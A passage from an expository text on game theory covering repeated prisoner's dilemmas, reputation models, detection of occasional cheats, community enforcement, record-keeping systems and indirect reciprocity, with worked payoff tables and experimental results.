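Small changes in what the agents want would have a similar effect. Wolitzky considers agents whose preferences vary slightly from round to round, so that each sometimes likes cooperating a little less than usual. An agent that is otherwise indifferent would presumably act on this variation rather than on an old signal it believes to be meaningless. Some belief-free equilibria may not survive this change, and theorists have not fully settled which ones do.

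Block and Levine prefer approximate equilibria, in which agents can gain at most a small amount by departing from their strategies. These strategies can be much simpler. But they leave unexplained why an agent doesn't misbehave for a while when it knows its partner has recently had very favourable signals about it. Block and Levine answer that the partner may have a slight chance of recognising directly that the agent has adopted a different strategy, which is enough to outweigh such small gains.

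### What do people do?

People in laboratory games sometimes punish more harshly than the theory recommends. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* experimentally tested Green and Porter's theory and that of Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in which firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. Monitoring made a large difference to whether participants colluded. Information about demand did not help them collude and may have reduced cooperation in some cases. Both theories explained some of the behaviour, but permanent price wars fitted the data better than the temporary ones for which the theories are known. In the running game, permanent and temporary price wars correspond to the first and third rules in the table, with values of 3.11 and 4.67 at δ = 0.9.

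Other experiments found more tolerance. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) found that people cooperated less as a public signal became less reliable. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied games in which chance sometimes reversed a player's choice, and the partner saw only the result. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that players did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that players tried to return to cooperation after a punishment.

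*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring of the same prisoner's dilemma. People sustained cooperation under all three, and their strategies were more lenient when signals were noisy.

Cooperation under private monitoring is surprising if one takes Matsushima's result as a prediction. In his argument, an agent dismisses a bad signal because it is certain that its partner cooperated. Participants in a laboratory can't be certain of that, since some of them defect. A bad signal therefore gives them a reason to think a little worse of their partner, and they can react to it without being indifferent between two actions.

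## How long can a cheat keep a good reputation?

An agent that thinks a little worse of its partner after a bad signal is treating the partner's past conduct as evidence of its disposition. Economists who study reputation usually mean a belief of this kind, which requires some initial doubt about what kind of agent one is facing. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) contrasts this with a looser use of the word. Under grim trigger, an agent that defects might be said to lose its reputation for cooperating, but its partner has learned nothing about its disposition, because each knew from the start that the other was selfish.

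Theorists usually model doubt about an agent by supposing that it might be a commitment type, which follows a fixed rule whatever its payoff. Other agents start with an estimate of how likely this is and revise it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old odds by how much more likely a committed agent was than a selfish one to do what they just saw. If a committed agent always cooperates and a selfish one cooperates half the time, each act of cooperation doubles the odds that the agent is committed. So a selfish agent can improve its reputation by behaving as a committed one would.

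### Imitating a reciprocator

Backward induction rules out cooperation in the running game when both agents know which round is the last. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a slight doubt about whether one player is selfish is enough to restore it. In the model, that player is probably selfish, but there is a small chance p that it can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move.

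If the selfish player defects against a partner who has just cooperated, it reveals that it is selfish. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game. Before then, the partner can test the player by cooperating until the player first defects. In the running game, compared with mutual defection, the partner loses 1 if the player is selfish and gains 4 per round if it is a reciprocator. With n rounds left, the expected gain from the test is at least 4pn − 1, where p is the probability that the player is a reciprocator. If p is 1%, the test is worthwhile with more than 25 rounds left.

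The selfish player therefore has a lot of cooperation to lose. Kreps and colleagues prove that it will imitate tit-for-tat as long as enough rounds remain. With the running game's payoffs, that means more than 3.5/p + 2 rounds, or 352 if p is 1%. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds the player imitates tit-for-tat for at least 96% of the rounds.

The bound is loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. The exact answer is easier to find if the partner moves first in each round. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) analyses and tests this version. In the last round of the running game, a selfish second mover will defect, so the first mover cooperates only if it puts the chance that the other is a reciprocator at 20% or more. One round earlier, 4% is enough, because a selfish second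 mover may still cooperate to protect its reputation. The required chance falls to a fifth with each step back, to 0.8% and then 0.16%. With p at 1%, cooperation is therefore certain until three rounds from the end. Even if p is one in a million, it is certain until nine rounds from the end.

In those final rounds the selfish player chooses at random whether to cooperate. Each time it cooperates, its reputation improves, because a selfish player might well have defected. Its reputation is therefore best shortly before it defects.

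Imitating a reciprocator can work even if nobody is fooled. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the partner knows that the player is selfish, but the player isn't sure that the partner knows. The player imitates a reciprocator in the hope of deceiving the partner, and the partner pretends to be deceived because it benefits too.

What the partner suspects about the player matters more than how strongly it suspects it. Suppose the partner suspects only that the player enjoys mutual cooperation, much like the people with a conscience in Frank's theory. If everyone knows that the partner is selfish, both still defect throughout. If each suspects that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until near the end or defect from the start.

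### What a reputation is worth

Reputation has its clearest effects when one patient agent meets a series of partners who each deal with it once and know how it treated the others. Partners of this kind would defect in the running game even against a certain cooperator, so Mailath uses a different game, in which customers want to trust an honest firm. Suppose the firm is a restaurant that chooses how much effort to put into its cooking, while the customer chooses between an expensive dish and a cheap one (the restaurant's payoff comes first):

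| | Customer orders the expensive dish | Customer orders the cheap dish |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single meeting, the restaurant does better with low effort whatever the customer orders. The customer foresees this and orders the cheap dish, so the restaurant earns 1. If the game repeats, every customer can see past effort, and δ is at least 0.5, the restaurant's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 1 to 2.

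Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that when the restaurant is patient, a small chance that it is a committed type, which always makes a high effort, removes most of this range. Suppose customers put that chance at 1%. A customer orders the cheap dish only if she thinks high effort is no more than 50% likely. If the restaurant then makes a high effort, later customers at least double their estimate that it is committed. After this happens six times, the estimate is at least 64%, so every later customer orders the expensive dish.

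A selfish restaurant can always make a high effort every day. At worst, it then earns nothing for the first six days and 2 per day afterwards, which is worth 2δ⁶. No equilibrium can give it less, because it would switch to this plan. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives the general proof, which also relies on a fixed limit on how many times partners can fail to respond as they would to a committed agent.

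| Initial chance that the restaurant is committed | Most surprises possible | Guaranteed payoff at δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.99 | At δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| One in a million | 19 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

(In the bottom row at δ = 0.9, reputation guarantees nothing beyond the 1 that low effort earns anyway.)

The argument holds whatever other types customers consider possible, as long as they give some chance to the committed one. It also extends to noisy signals, which Fudenberg and Levine covered in 1992. Suppose customers see only whether past meals were good, and that a meal is bad 10% of the time after high effort and 30% after low effort. If everyone knows that the restaurant is selfish, it can earn at most 1.5, because customers have to respond to some bad meals that happen despite high effort. If customers think there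 is a small chance that it is committed, a patient enough restaurant earns close to 2 in every equilibrium.

All this assumes that each customer cares only about today's meal. A partner who stays also considers its own future, and may not respond to honest conduct as such a customer would. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) study such partners in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*. Such results generally require the partner to be much less patient than the agent with the reputation, and they are fragile when both are equally patient and see each other's moves perfectly.

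### Counting the evidence against a hidden cheat

Suppose, as with the bad meals, that a bad outcome follows honest play 10% of the time and cheating 30% of the time. An observer starts out thinking that an agent is equally likely to be honest or to be a cheat who cheats in every round. Each bad outcome triples the odds that the agent is a cheat, and each good one multiplies them by 7/9, so it takes between four and five good outcomes to make up for a bad one.

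Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A bad outcome adds ln 3, or 1.099, to the log odds against the agent, and a good one subtracts 0.251. If the agent really does cheat every time, the average evidence per round is

0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 = 0.154.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln 20, or 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.154 gives about 20 rounds.

Now suppose the agent cheats one time in ten. Bad outcomes follow 12% of its rounds instead of 10%. An observer who compares this pattern with honest play gains, on average,

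0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90) = 0.0021

per round, and needs about 1,400 rounds to reach the same odds.

| How often the agent cheats | Bad outcomes | Average evidence per round | Rounds to reach 20 to 1 | Times it has cheated by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 30% | 0.154 | 20 | 20 |
| Every other round | 20% | 0.044 | 67 | 34 |
| One round in ten | 12% | 0.0021 | 1,400 | 140 |
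| One round in a hundred | 10.2% | 0.000022 | 136,000 | 1,360 |

When cheating is rare, the evidence per round shrinks with the square of the cheating rate. An agent that cheats a tenth as often takes about a hundred times as many rounds to catch, so it commits about ten times as many breaches before the observer reaches 20 to 1. An impatient agent may still prefer to cheat often, because it values later breaches less.

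These figures are averages that assume the observer starts from even odds, and luck can shorten or lengthen the wait considerably. If the observer starts at 99 to 1 in favour of honesty, it needs about 50 rounds to reach 20 to 1 against the constant cheat, and about 3,600 against the one that cheats one time in ten. An observer that starts from even odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 against an honest agent.

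The observer also has to consider the possibility of occasional cheating. If it considers only honest play and constant cheating, an agent that cheats one time in ten will look more honest as the rounds go on. That agent produces bad outcomes 12% of the time, which is much closer to the 10% expected from honest play than to the 30% expected from constant cheating. After about 34 rounds, the average odds are 20 to 1 that it is honest. Any agent that cheats less than about 43% of the time will eventually pass as honest to such an observer.

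### Why a false reputation wears out

An observer who considers the right possibilities and never forgets will eventually catch a steady cheat. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that an agent cannot keep others in doubt forever by varying its behaviour either, provided that signals are noisy but informative and honest conduct would not be an equilibrium of a single meeting. Under these conditions, in every equilibrium the others eventually learn that a selfish agent is not committed to honest conduct.

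Customers cannot stay in doubt about the restaurant forever. If they did, years of meals would have failed to separate a selfish restaurant from a committed one, which is possible only if customers expect both to behave in almost the same way. They would therefore order the expensive dish, and one more bad meal would hardly change their minds. A selfish restaurant could then make a low effort, gain 1 and lose almost nothing. It would do this repeatedly, and customers would learn from its meals that it was selfish.

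This argument depends on noisy monitoring. If customers could see the restaurant's effort directly, a single lapse would prove that it was not committed to high effort and could turn every later customer away. A selfish restaurant might then make a high effort forever, and customers would never learn that it was selfish. When monitoring is noisy, no single lapse proves that the restaurant is selfish, so it is tempted to lapse repeatedly, and customers eventually find out.

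This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which guarantees a patient agent nearly the full value of commitment, because the bound applies to the average payoff as judged from the start of the game. For a given level of patience, it guarantees a high payoff only while others think commitment is likely enough. As they grow more certain that the agent is selfish, the patience required rises until it exceeds the agent's, and then the bound no longer guarantees a high payoff.

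By that time the agent may have little left to lose. With δ at 0.99, payoffs after round 1,400 make up less than a millionth of the game's total value at the start, so an agent that cheats one time in ten can nearly ignore its eventual exposure. With δ at 0.999, those payoffs make up about a quarter of the total.

A selfish agent can even do better than one that is always honest. Mailath points out that customers will order the expensive dish even if the restaurant makes a high effort only slightly more than half the time. A reputation for this would be worth almost 2.5 per day, compared with 2 for perfect honesty. The selfish restaurant therefore uses up its reputation by occasionally making a low effort, and later customers get a worse deal than earlier ones.

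Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing doubt about what an agent is like. For example, a restaurant may change owners without its customers noticing, so even a long run of good or bad meals never settles what the present owner is like.

### When observers forget

Doubt also persists if observers have short memories. Suppose each customer can see exactly how much effort the restaurant made on the last few days, but nothing earlier. A selfish restaurant with a clean recent record looks just like a committed one, so it can exploit the next customer and then make an effort for a few days until its visible record is clean again.

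Customers who arrive during the recovery can see the lapse, so they know that the restaurant is selfish. They may trust it anyway, because it has a reason to behave well until the lapse drops out of view. Trust has to return gradually, since a restaurant that regained it at once would have no reason to put in high effort. These customers help rebuild a reputation they know is false, and the restaurant then exploits a later customer who can no longer see the lapse.

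A longer memory doesn't always help. If customers see only the number of bad days, counting them over a hundred days instead of ten means that a lapse affects a hundred later customers instead of ten, but it changes each one's impression much less. The restaurant can escape a bad reputation more easily if it can delete bad entries from its record, or close and reopen under another name.

Forgetting can also be useful. A rating system might give each seller one of a few grades and show buyers only the grade. Buyers then never see enough outcomes to become sure that a seller is selfish, so the seller still has a reputation worth protecting. Mehmet Ekmekci showed in 2011 that if there is some initial chance that the seller is committed, a suitable system with finitely many grades can keep the seller's expected payoff close to the full value of commitment after any history. Some buyers may still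 do badly, because they will trust a grade that a selfish seller is about to exploit.

### When honest acts look dishonest

Concern for reputation helps the restaurant's customers because the acts that impress them are also good for them. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described a car mechanic whose concern for reputation does not help customers. Suppose half of all cars need a new engine and half need a tune-up. The right repair gives the motorist a payoff of 1, and the wrong one gives her -2. A good mechanic wants what is best for the motorist, but a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists know which repairs the mechanic did in the past, but not which ones the cars needed.

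A bad mechanic's repairs are worth −0.5 on average, so motorists stay away once the odds that he is bad exceed 2 to 1. Each engine replacement doubles those odds, even if the mechanic is good and always does the right repair. Suppose the odds are 1.5 to 1 and a good mechanic's next car needs a new engine. Replacing the engine would raise the odds to 3 to 1 and end his business, whereas a tune-up would prove that he isn't bad. If δ is above 0.75 and he would have steady trade once he has proved this, he does better to do the tune-up, even though it is the wrong repair.

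Motorists can foresee this. A mechanic who does only tune-ups is also wrong half the time, so they now stay away at any odds above 1 to 1. An engine replacement at any odds above 1 to 2 would then drive them away, and the same reasoning continues down to the slightest suspicion. The good mechanic loses all his customers, although he wants only to do the right repair.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) identifies two conditions behind such cases. Partners can refuse to deal, and every act that would make them want to deal might also be a sign of a bad type. The damage can occur even if partners think the agent may be committed to honest conduct, provided they don't think this too likely. In *Essays on Self-Referential Games* (Block, 2014), the problem disappears when partners can read the agent's intentions perfectly. If they make errors in reading them, overcoming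 the problem also requires replacing the agent occasionally.

### Revealing the past in the laboratory

The theory of Kreps and colleagues would explain why cooperation in long games with a known end usually lasts until the final few rounds. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. But Cox and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 25% of participants individually behaved as the theory predicts.

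Cox and colleagues tested whether the pattern depends on doubt about the partner's type. They recruited 264 students, half as first movers and half as second movers. Each student played five ten-round games, each with a new partner, and then five more against other partners. Before the second set, the experimenters showed the second movers how their partners had played in the first. In one version, the first movers saw their partners' histories too. The students had not known during the first set that their play would be revealed.

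Cooperation rose when a second mover's history showed that it had defected near the end, contrary to the theory. In theory, such a history leaves no doubt that the second mover is not a committed reciprocator, so both sides should defect from the first round.

| | Only first movers' histories revealed | Both sides' histories revealed |
|---|---|---|
| First movers cooperated, first set | 43.2% | 42.9% |
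| First movers cooperated, second set | 53.4% | 60.9% |
| Second movers willing to return cooperation, first set | 56.4% | 57.0% |
| Second movers willing to return cooperation, second set | 67.5% | 73.1% |

The gap between the two versions in the second set is weak evidence on its own, with two-sided p-values of 0.126 and 0.141. Individual behaviour gives stronger evidence. When both histories were visible, 38 of the 67 second movers had usually either defected at their first opportunity or cooperated for a while and then defected. According to the theory, all 38 should have defected from the start in the second set, but only 10 usually did. Among first movers who had usually opened with a defection, 73% switched to opening with cooperation, compared with 32% when they could not see their partners' histories.

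First movers who had been trusting in the first set opened with cooperation much less often when they could see that their partner was a habitual defector, and they stopped cooperating sooner. Those who had been distrustful cooperated slightly more with such partners. Cox and colleagues report that bad histories did not reduce trust, but this is true only of the distrustful first movers.

Cox and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, in which each player guesses how long the other will reciprocate and plans to stop just before then. If all stopping points seem equally likely, a player should cooperate until the next-to-last round. A history of cooperating until round eight is then good news to a player who had expected a defection in round two. An experiment by Kagel and McGee supports this explanation. Teams of two discussed their moves in a private chat. They tried to defect one round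 before their opponents and showed no sign of trying to pass as reciprocators.

The results count more against backward induction than against treating reputation as evidence. First movers learned from the histories roughly when a partner would stop cooperating, but they did not reason back from the last round to the first. The histories were also unusually candid, because the players who made them did not know that strangers would later read them.

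## What must strangers know about each other's past?

When two agents in a large community meet only once, only a defector's later partners can punish the defection. Economists call punishment by later partners community enforcement, and it usually requires those partners to know something about what the defector did.

### Communities without records

Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that a community of limited size can sustain cooperation even if its members see no records and do not recognise each other. Everyone starts by cooperating and defects forever after meeting a defector. If one agent cheats, its victim defects against the next partner, that partner defects against the one after, and eventually the original cheat meets only defectors. Agents who care enough about the future therefore never cheat.

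Ellison himself pointed out that the infection starts anyway if just one member always defects, whatever the others do. Heller and Mohlin (2017) take this weakness as their starting point in *Observations on Cooperation*. In a community of 100 that pairs off at random every round, one such member would turn nearly half of the others into defectors by the sixth round and almost all of them by the ninth. Even a community of 10,000 would last only about sixteen rounds. A member who knows this will assume that the infection is under way even after a long run of cooperative partners, and so has no reason to hold back from defecting.

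Studying the best size for a group, Sugaya and Wolitzky confirm that a single bad type completely destroys cooperation when patient members punish in this way. Even under the best of a more robust class of strategies, each additional bad type reduces cooperation by a constant factor. If each member has a 1% chance of being a bad type, the best group size is on the order of a hundred. The problem largely disappears when patient members can recognise each other, because each pair can then treat its meetings as a separate repeated game, and a bad type spoils only its own relationships. This works only if the same two agents meet often enough.

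### Seeing a few past actions

In Heller and Mohlin's model, strangers from a very large population meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each sees a few actions drawn at random from its partner's whole history of play with others. Most agents are fully patient and choose the strategy with the highest payoff, but a tiny share are commitment types, some of whom defect at random. A partner whose sample contains more defections is therefore more likely to defect again.

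What happens next depends on two quantities. If the payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, g is the extra amount an agent gets by defecting against a cooperator, and l is the amount it loses by cooperating with a defector. In the running game, defecting gains 1 in either case, and mutual cooperation is worth 4 more than mutual defection, so g and l are both 1/4. That puts the running game exactly on the boundary between two kinds of prisoner's dilemma. Changing one payoff at a time gives an example of each:

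| | Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Gain from defecting against a defector | g | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tempting game | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Risky game | 6 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Community enforcement requires agents to cooperate with partners who have good records and defect against those who have bad ones. The tempting game gives agents the opposite incentive. Defecting gains 2 against a partner who will cooperate but only 1 against a partner who will defect, and it damages the agent's own record equally in both cases. An agent willing to defect against a partner with a bad record would therefore be even more willing to defect against one with a good record. Partners then treat habitual defectors at least as well as anyone else, so habitual defection is the best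 strategy. Heller and Mohlin prove that whenever g exceeds l, constant defection is the only stable outcome, however many past actions agents see.

The proof assumes that agents respond only to what they see of their partner. For agents that can also respond to the date and to their own past, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible.

In the risky game, agents gain most by defecting against the partners who must be punished to sustain cooperation. Nearly universal cooperation is stable if each agent sees at least two of a partner's past actions. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some cooperate and others defect.

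Suppose that agents see two past actions and that the commitment types cooperate or defect at random. The equilibrium then requires one agent in ten to react to a single defection. Each defection turns up in the samples of two later partners on average. If one in ten of them reacts, and each reaction lowers the agent's payoff from 5 to −1, a defection will reduce the agent's later payoffs by 2 × 0.1 × 6, or 1.2. Whether this is enough to deter it depends on the present partner:

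| Defections in the partner's sample | Chance that the partner defects now | Gain from defecting now | Loss later | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | cooperate |
| 1 | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | either |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.2 | defect |

A partner with one visible defection has a 40% chance of being a commitment type, and commitment types defect half the time, which gives the 20% in the middle row.

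Enough agents must react to a single defection to deter it, but not so many that defection spreads. If no agents reacted, an agent could occasionally defect at almost no risk, because a sample would hardly ever contain two of its defections. If all agents reacted, each defection would lead two later partners to defect, each of those defections would lead to two more, and cooperation would collapse. If one agent in ten reacts, a defection leads to only 0.2 further defections on average, so the chain soon dies out.

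Agents who see one defection are indifferent about whether to react, as in the belief-free equilibria for private signals, but here the equilibrium is stable. Those who react earn more than the others when fewer than one in ten react, and less when slightly more than one in ten do. A population that imitates success will therefore move back towards one in ten.

In the running game, an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. Many strategies can then sustain cooperation in equilibrium, but none is evolutionarily stable, because a small group of agents could switch together to another strategy without doing worse than the rest.

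### Hiding how a partner treated defectors

As Vanderschraaf noted, a defection may be cheating or punishment, so Heller and Mohlin ask what happens when observers also learn something about the other player in each meeting. The table shows when cooperation can be stable if agents see at least two past meetings. In the last column, the temptation rises further, to 8.

| What agents see of a partner's past meetings | Risky game | Tempting game | Temptation of 8 |
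|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actions only | yes | no | no |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | yes | yes | no |
| Both sides' actions | yes | yes | no |
| The partner's actions towards cooperators only | yes | yes | yes |

The second row covers complaints that an outsider cannot settle, because observers learn that a meeting ended in conflict but not who was to blame. With a temptation of 8, a defector gains 3 and then loses 5 each time a later partner defects against it. Deterrence therefore requires each defection to provoke an average of at least 0.6 defections against the culprit. But the victim's record shows the same conflict, so the victim suffers just as many. Each defection then leads to at least 1.2 others, and defection takes over the population. With a temptation of 7, deterrence requires an average of only 0.4 defections against the culprit, so the total can stay below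 1.

Showing both sides' actions clears the victim of blame but fails at the same point. With a temptation of 8, agents have to punish so often that at least 60% of partners whose record shows a single defection against a cooperator were only punishing somebody else. Such a partner will probably cooperate with an agent who has a clean record. A partner seen in a mutual defection is more likely to be a habitual defector, so agents want to defect against it. As a result, defecting against a defector damages an agent's own record, and agents lose their reason to punish.

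Hiding what the partner did to defectors solves the problem in every prisoner's dilemma. If the partner's opponent defected, observers learn only that the opponent defected, so defecting against a defector never harms an agent's reputation.

In the tempting game, suppose that a visible defection reduces an agent's later payoffs by 2.4. Defecting against a partner who is certain to cooperate gains 2 immediately but loses 2.4 later, so the agent cooperates. If the partner is 50% likely to defect, defecting gains 1.5 on average. Half the time nobody will see it, so the expected loss is only 1.2, and the agent defects. The agent therefore has more reason to defect against bad partners than against good ones, as in the risky game.

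### Records that keep the context

Agents in Heller and Mohlin's model see scattered episodes from a partner's past. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) studies records that follow an agent through life. Newcomers constantly replace agents who leave, and each agent sees only its partner's current record. Errors occasionally corrupt the records, and the main results cover the case where agents live long and errors are rare.

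A record is first-order if it depends only on the agent's own actions, and second-order if it also depends on what each partner did to the agent. eBay is an example of a first-order system, since users learn nothing about how a seller's earlier partners behaved. On Airbnb, users can also look up what a prospective partner wrote about earlier partners.

Second-order records, which show an agent's past actions and its partners' actions towards it, are enough for cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma. Each agent is in good or bad standing. Two agents in good standing cooperate, and both sides defect if either is in bad standing. Suppose Ann is in good standing and defects against Bob. If Bob cooperated, he must have been in good standing too, so Ann cheated and falls into bad standing. If Bob defected, he was in bad standing, and Ann stays in good standing. Ann's record doesn't need to include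 Bob's own record, because his action towards her reveals his standing. Agents in bad standing can eventually regain good standing.

Heller and Mohlin's agents could not cooperate at a temptation of 8, even when they saw both sides' actions. The difference is that these agents have to infer a partner's standing from a few isolated meetings, in a population that includes commitment types, while Clark and colleagues' records contain a continually updated judgment of that standing.

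A first-order record must treat a defection against a cheat the same as a defection against an honest partner. This does little harm if agents have what Clark and colleagues call an unprofitable punishment, an action that hurts the partner but would not be profitable to use against a cooperator. Walking away, the punishment in Vanderschraaf's communities, could be one. Suppose the running game has a third option, walking away, which gives both sides 1 whatever the other does. An agent who walks away from a cooperator then leaves both of them with 1 instead of 5. The community can therefore let agents walk away freely and penalise only defection.

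The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such option. For this game, Clark and colleagues consider only equilibria in which every agent strictly prefers its action and no pair settles on an outcome that is worse for both than another available to them. In these equilibria, first-order records support either full cooperation or none. Full cooperation requires l to exceed g by a wide enough margin, though any margin is enough if the gain from defecting is small. Neither the running game nor the tempting game meets this condition.

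When the gain from defecting is large, cooperation also depends on agents who, at certain points in their records, cooperate even with partners who are about to defect. Clark and colleagues call them supercooperators. Cooperating protects their records, because a first-order record would count even a justified defection against them. Without supercooperators, too many agents would damage their own records by punishing others and end up always defecting.

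### When agents can delete entries

Sellers sometimes persuade unhappy customers to take down a bad review. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025), agents can delete any entry from their records before they meet a new partner. The partner sees what remains, but not how long the agent has been active.

If an agent can delete entries from its record but cannot invent good ones, the community can reward a long list of good entries but cannot punish defection. An agent can always defect, delete the new entry and start the next round with the record it had before. Its continuation value, which is what it can expect to earn from the next round on, therefore never falls. Rewards are the only incentive left, and they cannot grow forever. Once an agent is close to the best treatment anyone receives, it defects and deletes the evidence.

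This limits how often an agent will cooperate over its whole life. In the running game, each act of cooperation gives up 1. To make up for that, the agent's continuation value per round has to rise by at least (1−δ)/δ. The value always lies between 1 and 6, so it can rise by 5 at most. An agent can therefore expect to cooperate no more than

5δ/(1−δ)

times in its life. Here δ combines the chance of surviving to the next round with the weight the agent gives to that round if it does survive. With that weight at 0.9, the limit is about 45 times even for an agent that lives almost forever.

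| Average life | Highest possible share of cooperative actions |
|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 89% |
| 100 rounds | 34% |
| 1,000 rounds | 4.4% |
| 10,000 rounds | 0.4% |

These are upper limits, and real equilibria may fall far short of them. Pei proves that the share of cooperation approaches zero as lives grow longer, for any fixed degree of patience. Longer lives usually make cooperation easier, but here long-lived agents spend nearly all their lives at the top, where the community has nothing more to offer them. The theorem requires lives to lengthen faster than patience grows. If agents gave the next round full weight whenever they survived to see it, the upper limit on cooperation would stay at about 99%, which rules out very little.

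Adding false entries is just as damaging if the records are noisy. An agent that can add entries can give itself tomorrow's record today, so its continuation value never rises. The community can then only lower this value, and noise means that honest agents sometimes lose value too, until they have too little left to lose for punishment to deter them. Without noise, agents who can only add entries can still cooperate fully under grim trigger, because an honest agent never acquires a bad entry and cannot gain by inventing one.

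### Juniors and seniors

When agents can delete entries, Pei finds that those with moderately long lives can still cooperate a little in games like the tempting game, but not in games like the risky game. This is the reverse of the earlier result.

In his equilibrium, juniors are agents who have never cooperated, and seniors have at least one cooperative act on record. Seniors always defect, while juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. Juniors cooperate because doing so once makes them seniors, and later juniors will then cooperate with them.

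In the tempting game, with an average life of ten rounds and the weight on the next round again at 0.9, about 11% of agents are juniors in equilibrium, and a junior cooperates with another junior 23% of the time. A senior gets 7 when it meets a junior and 1 when it meets another senior, or 1.65 on average. Becoming a senior is worth 1.23 to a junior. Cooperating with a senior lowers a junior's payoff in that round by only 1, so juniors prefer to do it. Cooperating with another junior lowers it by 1.23 on average, because the junior gives up a chance to exploit the other, so juniors are indifferent between cooperating and defecting when they meet each other.

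Each agent cooperates about once in its life, so only about 10% of all actions are cooperative. If the average life exceeds 45 rounds, the equilibrium disappears, because there are too few juniors to make seniority worth having.

The result reverses because seniors, the agents with the best records, always defect, so the community can reward them only if others will cooperate with known defectors. An agent gives up less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator in the tempting game (1 instead of 2), but more in the risky game. In the risky game, anyone willing to cooperate with a senior is therefore at least as willing to cooperate with a junior, so seniority brings no advantage and nobody works to earn it.

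In the running example, cooperation fails if agents can delete entries from their records, and also if they can add entries to noisy records. These results apply to first-order records and to equilibria that survive small random changes in what agents want.

In an earlier version of the paper, Pei (2024) suggests that a review site could help by showing only the average rating from the past six months, because a seller could then no longer preserve an old reputation by deleting new reviews. Showing only the most recent reviews, however old they are, would not help, because the seller can keep them on display by preventing new ones. Taking a new identity resembles deleting the whole record at once, and matters most where newcomers get good terms.

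Entries in a record can also disappear by accident. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, Li and Lukyanov (2025) study agents who act twice, once when young and once when old. If a young agent defects against an old partner who cooperates, the young agent gets a mark that only its next partner will see. Some agents are honest by nature, and the rest are selfish and differ in how much they would lose by being exploited.

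Suppose 40% of agents are honest and the temptation is the same as in the tempting game. In equilibrium, 41% of selfish young agents cooperate with partners who have no mark. If one mark in ten vanishes before anyone sees it, that share falls to 17%, and if one in six vanishes, it falls to zero. The share falls so quickly because when fewer young agents cooperate, a clean record is worth less in old age, which gives young agents less reason to keep one.

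### When observers disagree

Without a public record, two agents may form different opinions of a third. Researchers study this problem under the name "indirect reciprocity", usually in models where one agent at a time decides whether to help another. The running game amounts to two such decisions, since each agent can give up 1 to give its partner 5.

In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring, in which agents help those who have helped others often enough. The simplest version considers only the recipient's last action. Like any first-order record, it counts a justified refusal as a bad act, so an agent who refuses someone with a bad record gets a bad record too, and refusals spread in a chain. If agents misread 1% of actions, help eventually falls from 100% to 50%, the same as if they tossed coins. Heller and Mohlin's rule for the risky game is a variant of image scoring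 that stops these chains, because most agents overlook a single defection.

Standing rules take the recipient's standing into account. Under simple standing, an agent loses its good name only by refusing to help someone in good standing. Under stern judging, it also loses its good name by helping someone in bad standing. If the whole community shares one judgement of each agent, and that judgement is wrong 1% of the time, agents help 99% of the time under either rule.

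Private errors, by contrast, spread disagreement. Suppose that Ann thinks well of Carol, Bob mistakenly thinks badly of her, and Dave refuses to help her. Under stern judging, Bob approves of Dave and Ann disapproves. If Dave had helped Carol instead, Ann would have approved and Bob would not. Ann and Bob therefore disagree about Dave whatever he does, and later about the people Dave deals with.

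Once two observers disagree about someone, only another error can bring their opinions back together. If every observer errs independently 1% of the time, two who start in full agreement will agree about only 75% of people after 17 rounds of judgement. In the long run they will agree about half, which is no better than chance.

| Rule, with a 1% error rate | Help when everyone shares one judgement | Help when judgements are private |
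|---|---|---|
| Image scoring (last action only) | 50% | 50% |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 99% | 98% |

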